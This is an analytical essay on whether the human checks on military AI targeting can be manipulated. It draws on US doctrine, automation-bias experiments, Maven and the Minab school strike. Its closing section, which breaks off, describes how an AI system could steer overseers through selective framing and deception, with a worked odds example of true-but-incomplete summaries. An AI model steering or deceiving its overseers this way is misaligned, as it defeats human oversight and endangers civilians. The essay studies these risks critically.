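# Can human checks on military AI be manipulated by people or by machines?

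## The human checks on military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance footage, propose targets, guide missiles and shoot down incoming rockets. Governments that field such systems nearly always say that people remain in charge. An analyst reads the software's output, a lawyer advises, a commander decides and an operator releases the weapon. Engineers test the equipment, legislators fund it and judges may have to rule on the consequences of its use. Each of these people is supposed to act as a check, able to stop or correct a use of force. Whether somebody could fool, bypass or remove them depends on what each can actually stop, which is easiest to see by following a single strike.

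### One strike, from sensor to courtroom

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes the six steps of the official American targeting sequence from the military's 2013 manual: the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, staff work out which weapons could do the job, the commander decides, the force carries out the strike, and someone assesses the result. Suppose the target is a building that software has flagged as a weapons store.

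Software of this kind is a decision-support system. It proposes targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. It may draw on drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel" in English) is a prominent example. In November 2023, the Israeli military described it as a tool that produces a recommendation for a human researcher. The stated goal was a full match between the machine's recommendation and the person's own identification.

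That researcher, or analyst, is the first person who can stop the strike. She can review the footage again, ask for more, or reject the recommendation. How well this check works depends on what else she can look at. If the recommendation arrives with the three images that support it but without the forty that don't, she is checking the software's work against evidence the software selected.

Staff officers then match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to people nearby. A legal adviser gives an opinion on whether the building is a lawful target and whether the likely civilian harm would be excessive. The adviser can object, but the commander decides, so the adviser stops a strike mainly by persuading someone.

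The order goes to an aircrew or a drone operator, who may notice, for example, a school bus. The law of war obliges attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, so they serve as a check as well as carrying out the order. After weapon release, there may still be a few seconds to steer a guided bomb away, after which no one can intervene.

The assessment that follows is mostly about whether the strike did what the commander wanted, and the result informs the next round of the targeting cycle. Military investigators, prosecutors and courts judge whether the strike was lawful. They act too late to save this building, and they can punish and deter only if someone kept a record of what the software recommended, what the analyst had in front of her and how long she looked at it.

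Two other checks came much earlier. Testers could have found that the software mistakes bakeries for arms depots, and kept it out of service. The legislature could have refused the money or attached conditions to it.

US doctrine has a shorter sequence for targets that turn up unexpectedly: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same people may all be present, but they have much less time.

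### Software that proposes, weapons that select

Unlike the Gospel, which relies on separate weapons to destroy targets, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human action. Israel's Harpy, an old example, is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. Its crew launches it toward an area, where it circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on the radar. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, describes the Harpy as basically autonomous, though its sensors cannot target people directly.

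The boundary between the two kinds of system matters because it determines which rules apply. The main American rulebook, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons but not other autonomous systems. At a US military technology demonstration in 2020, one system (TITAN) compiled data from many sensors, a second (Prometheus) turned the data into target coordinates, and a third (FIRESTORM) paired the coordinates with weapons. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, reports the view of Michael Meier, a senior army adviser on the law of war, that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive governs none of them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating this whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. Unless that argument is accepted, the program that picked the building in the strike above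 could be exempt from the directive's tests.

A separate set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the machine fires. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds while a person supervises and can intervene. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum but roughly matches these terms to the directive's. "In the loop" is about the same as a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

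Two nearly identical guns show the difference between a human on the loop and a human in the loop. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that shoots down missiles close to a ship, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires while the crew, who are on the loop, watch and can stop it. The army's land version, C-RAM, protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds, and its operator is in the loop, certifying the target before it fires. But a former C-RAM operator quoted by DiNapoli described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon, and thought it close to the limit of what people can react to in so short a time. A ship's crew who spent an hour discussing whether to switch to automatic may have had more real say than a soldier who pressed a button for every engagement.

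### A label without content

Oddities like this are one reason people have long complained about the phrase "human in the loop". Part of the complaint is that people get the rules wrong. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that Pentagon officials, think-tank staff and world leaders often cite an American human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist.

DiNapoli goes further, objecting that whether someone is "in the loop" depends on which process is being described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Worse, the phrase sets no minimum for human involvement. It covers an expert who corrects the machine's errors, but also someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on, and DiNapoli says it doesn't even require the person at the switch to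 be awake.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name the practice of making misleading claims about the human role in AI systems, by analogy with greenwashing. They write about civilian systems, and argue that suppliers had a motive to make such claims because the European Union's draft rules on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role. They suggest asking of any such claim what effect the person has on the decision and whether anybody has evidence of it. These are good questions to ask a defence ministry too.

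The phrase usefully describes the machine's default, which is either to wait for a person's approval or to carry on until someone says no, but it describes little else.

### Two rival standards

Diplomats and defence ministries have tried to set better standards. Directive 3000.09 requires the US Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

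The sentence requires the weapon to be designed so that judgment is possible. A separate clause requires the people who use it to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The US government explained in 2018 that the "appropriate" level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment can consist of deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without anyone approving individual shots. Allies have adopted similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

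Critics find this too loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) granted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures but still called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. The text may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect testing and human judgment if the rewrite sped up fielding. Meanwhile, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put the existing phrase into its draft defence bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what the judgment would look like. Enacting the phrase would make it harder for a defence secretary to delete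 but would leave it undefined.

The competing standard, meaningful human control, came out of the diplomatic debate on "killer robots". The campaign group Article 36 presented it to an international meeting of experts in 2014, with the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. States have never agreed on what the term means.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define meaningful human control, starting from a theory of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia fails the first condition because it drives behaviour even against reasons that the person recognises. Brainwashing fails the second because the behaviour responds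 to someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its crew and the organisation around them as one decision mechanism, and apply both conditions to it.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the *tracking* condition. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "there are children at the target". A system tracks P when both of these hold:

- if P were false, the system would not report P;
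- if P were true, the system would report P.

Tracking requires a system to get the right result across the range of situations it might meet, not only in present conditions. For example, an image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking also applies to people's reasons. If the facts change what a commander has moral reason to do, the system's behaviour must change accordingly.

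Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who is in no state to make choices at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. The same person has to meet both halves of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where everyone is honest but no one is in control. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that moral decisions are the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

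Their account implies, as they openly accept, that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it. The weapon responds to her reasons, however bad, and the attack can be traced back to her. The standard therefore ensures that someone can be blamed for harm and is in a position to prevent it, but not that this person is decent. This is a large gap for anyone worried about leaders misusing machines. Requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not close it either, because a wicked judgment would still count as human judgment.

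### Three cases

A missile skimming the sea leaves a ship's crew very little time, so a captain who expects an attack may switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. This meets the American standard, because the captain judged when and where to turn the gun on and the crew can override it. The Department of Defense also exempts supervised defences of crewed vessels against such attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons face. On the philosophers' account, whether humans have meaningful control depends on where the ship is. The gun picks out its targets by how they move, which is nearly all that matters on open water with no airliners about. In a crowded strait, the same gun under the same captain might fail the tracking condition. Supervised defence is hard to reconcile with other definitions of meaningful human control wherever the ship is, because they require that a person be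 able to intervene in time. DiNapoli thinks this requirement is unreasonably narrow, given that at least 30 countries already use autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems.

The Harpy is a harder case because its crew choose an area and a class of target, but not the particular radar. The directive doesn't count choosing a type of target as selecting a target, so in American service the Harpy would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior approval. Once it was approved, the human judgment could lie entirely in the decision to launch, provided the weapon kept to the time and area that the commander intended. But if the radar stood on the roof of a hospital, the munition would still respond to the signal, much as the classifier responded to snow.

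Scholars disagree about whether good planning can make up for this, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare two positions. The scholar Roorda holds that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedure keep control even with nobody involved at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and campaigner for robot arms control, insists on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda in principle, since control can work at a distance, but they doubt that today's commanders could manage it in practice. They borrow a list from the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general would have to weigh before launch, including whether the software can comply with the law in this particular battlespace and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Their doubt seems right for a city, but it is much weaker for an empty stretch of desert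 with one known air-defence site.

On paper, having an operator approve each target in a few seconds is the most human of the three arrangements. The weapon engages only targets the operator has selected, so it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If a separate decision-support system proposed the targets, the directive doesn't cover that system. One could argue that a few seconds in front of a poor screen doesn't allow an "appropriate" level of judgment, and the directive does require interfaces that allow informed decisions, but it sets no minimum time. Asaro's conditions include enough time to deliberate, which this operator plainly lacks.

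The answer is less obvious under tracking and tracing, because they also apply to people other than the operator. If someone further up understands what the software gets wrong, knows that operators will approve its output without much scrutiny, and accepts responsibility for the result, that person could have control. But if the people further up rely on the operator to catch mistakes, and the operator relies on the software, nobody has control. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, makes the second arrangement more likely.

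### What a working check needs

A check works when the person or body holding it has information, time, authority and independence, and is willing to use them. Job titles are a poor guide to who meets these conditions.

Our analyst has information if she can reach evidence that the software did not choose for her. She has time if she can look at it before the next recommendation arrives. She has authority if her refusal stops the strike, or at least sends it back. She has independence if her career and safety don't depend on her answer. Willingness is separate, because a person can have every means of refusing and see no reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar distinction when they ask for people who are both capable of preventing unwanted outcomes and motivated to do so.

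Independence is the condition that the literature neglects. DiNapoli tabulates four proposed definitions of meaningful human control, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Article 36, the Center for a New American Security and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. All four include information or understanding, and most include time to think or to intervene. None requires that the person be free of pressure from whoever wants the strike. The drafters had unpredictable machines in mind and seem to have assumed that the human operator could refuse.

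### Manipulated, bypassed, removed or merely wrong

Manipulating a check means making it give the wrong result while it still appears to work. Someone might give an analyst doctored intercepts, or a superior might pressure a lawyer into writing the opinion the superior wants. In both cases, the file would still contain every required approval.

Bypassing a check means leaving it intact but routing the decision around it. Staff might treat a planned target as urgent so that the shorter procedure applies, or put the contentious function into software that doesn't count as a weapon. Even if the lawyer is still honest and well informed, the question never reaches her.

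A cruder method is to remove the check. A ministry can abolish the post, dismiss the person who holds it, or switch a weapon from a mode that waits for approval to one that doesn't. It can also keep the post but remove the check in practice by appointing someone who will never object.

Honest error can cause the same civilian deaths as manipulation. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering control had shifted from one station on the bridge to another, and the crew became confused. DiNapoli recounts that in the backup mode they were using, the ship's software automatically offered control to other stations, which could then take the steering unilaterally. The navy at first blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators found that the design had made the crew's mistakes more likely.

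An investigator may be unable to tell error from subversion from a single bad strike. The two differ in whether the failure serves a person's purpose or an AI system's goal, and in what happens after the repair. A faulty touch screen stays fixed once it is repaired, but someone who needs the check to fail will look for another way. The categories also overlap, because a person who knows that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow in their pictures can exploit that unintentional error.

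None of this requires a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The *McCain*'s steering software had practically no intelligence, yet it helped leave a trained crew unsure who was steering their ship. Whoever controls a few ordinary features of a procedure can often control its outcome.

The clearest way to manipulate a human check is through the information the person receives. An analyst can't reject a target because of footage she never received, and a program that filters and ranks intelligence routinely determines what she receives. A check can also be manipulated through timing. According to an Israeli press report that DiNapoli cites, the Israeli military often ran out of good targets in earlier wars, and with AI it could assemble new ones faster than its forces attacked them. When another target is always waiting, each hour spent checking a doubtful one looks like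 a delay.

Defaults matter because if a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, a distracted supervisor approves it by saying nothing. The choice of options can also shape a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a case from moral philosophy in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. Jim makes the choice, but the captain designed it, and on one reading the captain is responsible. A planning tool that offers a commander three ways to hit a building, but no option to wait a day, limits the decision in a similar way on a smaller scale, even if nobody intended it to.

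Appointments need no technology at all. A minister who wants a different legal opinion can look for a different lawyer.

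## Why human approval can become a formality

Automation bias can lead an analyst to approve a bad target even when nobody has pressured, deceived or replaced her. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the software labels a bakery as an arms depot and the analyst approves the strike. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when no alert appears about the building next door and the analyst never looks at it.

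People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output in favor of their own mistaken judgment. Teaching operators to distrust their machines, as a cure for automation bias, would probably not have prevented this error.

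During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In the first accident, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting a Tornado jet and the missile's impact. The army then kept its launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before anything fired. In the second accident, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, and the system engaged automatically. The director seems not to have known, or to have forgotten, what the order would do, so more distrust of the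 software's judgment might not have helped. The group instead presents this accident as a human ratifying a machine's decision.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Accidents show that both mistakes happen but not how often. To find out, Horowitz and Kahn built a small game. Participants saw an aircraft and had to decide from features such as wing taper and tail shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. After they answered, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and they could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and its advice was randomly right or wrong.

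About 9,000 adults played, roughly a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Japan and Sweden. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that beginners know enough about AI to feel comfortable with it but too little to see its limits. That may be right, but changing an answer is not a mistake when the adviser is correct, so these rates show how much people rely on AI and only suggest how much they over-rely on it.

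A later experiment measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same game to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages are based on all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model predicts 18.2% for the civilians and 8.3% for the cadets. On both measures, the cadets' error rate was less than half the civilians'.

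Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as widespread algorithm aversion, though they concede that some people may have kept their answers out of ordinary confidence. The figure is probably inflated, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. If 702 people each played five easier rounds and had an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 easier rounds with an AI adviser, close to the 1,592 counted in the paper.

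The cadets' advantage is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The two surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and AI became far more familiar in between. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the cadets scored higher on AI knowledge and experience, but that background did not predict errors once the model controlled for which group a person was in. The cadets were also students who volunteered for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks, and no lives depended on their answers. The design can't detect errors of omission either, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

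### The power of a label

The instructions also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the adviser described as well tested and 4.6% with the other. These figures pool human and AI advisers. They are hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which puts the cadets' overall switching rate at 14%, so the ratio between the two rates deserves more trust than the rates themselves.

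Kahn and colleagues see this sensitivity as a good thing, since a tested system deserves more weight than an untested one. In the game, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, regardless of its label, and the cadets had no way to know that. This suggests, although the paper doesn't say so, that whoever writes the label can influence the operator. In an armed force, that might be a supplier, a programme office or a commander giving a briefing.

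The matched civilians hardly reacted to the label, changing their answers in 11.7% of rounds with the adviser described as well tested and 11.4% with the other. If training explains why the cadets differed, the same habit that helps them use honest test results well also makes them easier to mislead with false ones. In the full sample of 9,000, describing the AI as well tested raised switching towards its advice by a little under two percentage points, with the largest effect among people who already trusted AI.

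### When the reviewer has nothing to check against

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people who had only their memory to rely on, whereas the aircraft players could consult a guide. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or ally, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot, whose opinions were random, was scripted to describe itself as fallible and leave the decision to the participant.

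When a robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3% of the time in an online one with 423. They reversed their decision about whether to kill about as often. In the rounds with disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Accuracy fell because people were right more often than not, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually contradicting a correct answer.

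A humanlike body made little difference. Even when the machine was plain and displayed its answer in a text box, people reversed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and those who kept their answers had been more confident initially. Somewhat reassuringly, participants were less willing to abandon a first judgment of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

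These rates are not directly comparable with those of the cadets, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed. The task also did not resemble military procedure, and participants had no military expertise. Still, much of the gap probably comes from the missing guide. A person who can look at the evidence again has much more reason to stick to their judgment than one who only remembers a symbol that flashed past. An analyst who has three images that the software picked is somewhere between the two.

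People don't experience this as blind obedience. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned the machine's standing to advise them, and none reported simply doing as it recommended. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the system useful for intelligence but not for advice. That distinction is sensible unless the intelligence settles the moral question. An officer who would never accept a computer's judgment on whether it is right to bomb a school may well accept its identification of the building as a barracks.

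### A thousand proposals a day

The effect of an error rate in a war depends on how many proposals it applies to. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors wrongly approve 10 targets a day, or 300 over a 30-day month, while reviewers who catch 30% wrongly approve 35 a day, or 1,050 over the month.

Both teams' records would look good. If neither team rejects a sound proposal, about 99% of the first team's approvals are right, and about 96% of the second's. An inspector who checked twenty of the second team's approvals at random would have a roughly even chance of finding no errors. But if the first team, which is more careful, also wrongly rejected one sound proposal in ten, it would discard 95 good targets while stopping 40 bad ones, and a commander in a hurry would notice the lost targets more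 than the prevented errors.

Better software can lead to more missed errors if reviewers become less careful. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and its error rate falls from 5% to 2%. If the reviewers, who now rarely see it fail, catch only 30% of errors instead of 80%, the number they miss rises from ten a day to 14. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

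The obvious remedy is a second reviewer. Let *N* be the number of proposals, *e* the share that are wrong, *c*₁ the share of errors that the first reviewer catches, and *c*₂ the share of the remaining errors that the second reviewer catches. Then the number that gets through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂).

Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 errors. If the second reviewer checks the raw footage without knowing what he decided, and catches 80% of those errors, 2 remain. If she reads the same AI summary he did, she will tend to miss the same errors, because both reviewers lack the same information. If she catches only a tenth of them, 9 remain, and the second signature has hardly improved the check.

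Having independent reviewers doesn't make up for poor reviewing either. Two independent reviewers who each catch 30% of errors let through about 25 errors a day, more than twice as many as one good reviewer working alone.

### Maven and the speed of targeting

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS puts that at ten times what was possible before. Maven is the Pentagon's main targeting software, and the data company Palantir is its lead contractor. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other sources on one map. AI models draw a yellow box around a possible target, an operator selects it, the program ranks the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, and the operator can order the strike from the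 same screen. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official said image recognition had increased speed tenfold and language models had increased it a further fivefold.

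CSIS argues, plausibly, that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time obtaining data and 3% analysing it. If software obtains the data, they could spend far more time on analysis. But a commander can also use the time saved to strike more targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. He reports that former officials think the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that forces currently deploy such systems "primarily to maximize operational efficiency", by which he meant generating as many valuable targets as possible. None of this establishes the most important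 number, which is how many minutes a reviewer spent on each target.

Evidence on accuracy is thin too. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has improved considerably since then. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of the system in American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no sign that AI reduced it. This before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the war.

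### What the reviewers at Minab could see

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 123 children died by Bloomberg's count, and Iranian state media put the number at 168. The United States had earlier classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes to the site in 2019, but The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note went unseen because the military's systems did not communicate with each other. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

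Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new photographs with old ones. Ten honest reviewers provide about as much protection as one if they all rely on the same outdated entry.

Three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* say that staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform itself contained alerts. On this account, staff had the information, or at least knew it was missing, but lacked the time or the will to act on it. Their workload was also growing. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a report that staff added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential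 targets in the weeks before the attack.

Accounts still differ on how much AI is to blame. Semafor's sources blame people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review cite overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that settles very little about AI's role, because a person could have made the final decision under any of these accounts.

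### Lavender: hurried reviewers or permissive commanders?

There is a similar argument about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. According to the first reports, operators took only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected Israel's rules of engagement, that is, the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. But they make this point in a footnote based on one newspaper's reporting, so it doesn't settle the question.

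The two versions differ on where the fault lies. If the reviews took seconds, the check failed during review, and more time might have fixed it. If commanders set a permissive threshold, a reviewer could spend an hour on each name, apply the rule faithfully and still approve people who were not combatants, because the rule allowed that much doubt. "Automation bias" would be an odd name for this second failure, because the reviewer is following her commander's policy, which the software turns into a list of names.

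But both versions could be true, because a looser threshold also gives reviewers more work. In another invented example, software scores people by how closely they resemble known fighters. At a strict threshold it lists 200 people, 10 of them wrongly, and at a looser one it lists 1,000, 200 of them wrongly. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 2 through in the first case and 40 in the second. The looser threshold also leaves them a fifth of the time for each name. If that lowers their catch rate to 30%, 140 errors get through, and the commander has caused the increase by changing one setting, without giving the reviewers any instructions.

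### How leaders can use the bias

Someone who wants more strikes than honest review would allow can get them by ordinary means. The crudest is a quota. If a unit must deliver 100 targets a day and its software proposes 110, reviewers can reject only ten, however many are wrong. A tight deadline is less obvious. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research on time-critical decision aids which found that people under time pressure scrutinise recommendations less and accept more of them. A leader can get the same effect by cutting the number of reviewers without changing the deadline.

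The wording of manuals and briefings can also affect how much staff trust a system. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, they would hold senior officers responsible rather than attribute the failure to the operator's psychology. The experiment with the labels suggests that an explicit order may be unnecessary, and that telling a well-trained officer the system has passed extensive tests might be enough. The experimental advisers offered little beyond a verdict and perhaps a stock phrase, so software that could give arguments for its verdict might sway more people.

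All these tools have innocent uses, which makes abuse hard to prove. Wars impose deadlines, somebody has to choose a threshold, and leaving a target list unused may allow the enemy to launch missiles. The reporting on Minab describes haste and neglect but does not show that anyone wanted the review to fail. Intent is easier to judge once a commander has seen the error figures. A commander who learns that reviewers miss most mistakes at forty seconds per target, and keeps that limit, has knowingly accepted those mistakes.

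### What training and design can do

Defenders of human review reply that people can learn to use these systems well, and some evidence supports them. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians. In the nine-country survey, among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the AI's advice. Their accuracy in deciding when to switch rose with that background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

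Interface design can also reduce overreliance on AI. Romeo and Conti, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs push users to evaluate the output critically and verify it independently, and that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. Holbrook and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals.

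It is unclear how far this carries over to targeting. Participants in the drone simulation had to give an answer before the robot gave its own, with unlimited time to think, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Thinking first is of limited use to people who have nothing to check the answers against. Maven's demonstrations also reverse the recommended order by showing the yellow box before the operator has formed a view. An independent first look would mean showing some analysts the footage without the box, which would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

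Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. It argues that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that the gains level off after about seven. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The group also maintains in its paper that the difference between manual and automatic modes is meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which makes five seconds a strange minimum. It calls the delay necessary but not sufficient. The delay would not prevent a mistake like Minab, because nobody can discover in five seconds that a naval building became a school years ago.

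Software might serve as a second reviewer. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that compared old and new satellite images for every target could plausibly have found the school's new walls, and fatigue wouldn't affect it by target 900. Whether it amounts to a second reviewer depends on *c*₂, which in turn depends on whether the program uses fresh images or the same database that held the outdated entry. Someone also has to act on what it finds. If CNN's sources are right, the platform was already showing warnings about old intelligence to people in a hurry before the strike on Minab.

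## How an AI system can steer its overseers

If tired people tend to approve whatever software proposes, it matters whether the software pushes them in a particular direction. Discussions of this often treat as one three things that require very different abilities.

A system can steer people without intending to, because it has to select, rank and word what they see. Any program that sorts or summarises information can do this, even a crude one. A system can also be persuasive because its training rewarded answers that people liked, which takes fluent language and some statistical knowledge of what convinces readers. Deliberate deception takes much more: a goal that the truth would obstruct, an estimate of what the overseer believes, and enough consistency to maintain a false story. Current models often steer people unintentionally. They can also persuade, and they bluff rivals in games,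 but successful bluffing doesn't show whether they would deceive the people they work for.

### Misleading people with true statements

Suppose an analyst starts at even odds on whether a building is a weapons store. A photograph of a truck at the door is twice as likely if the building is a store as if it isn't. A photograph of children in the yard is ten times as likely if it isn't. Three truck photographs raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. One photograph of the children then divides the odds by ten, to 0.8 to 1, or about 44%. (This treats the photographs as independent, which overstates the weight of the truck photographs.) A summary that accurately describes the trucks but leaves out the children would therefore make her about twice as confident as she would be if she had seen all the photographs.

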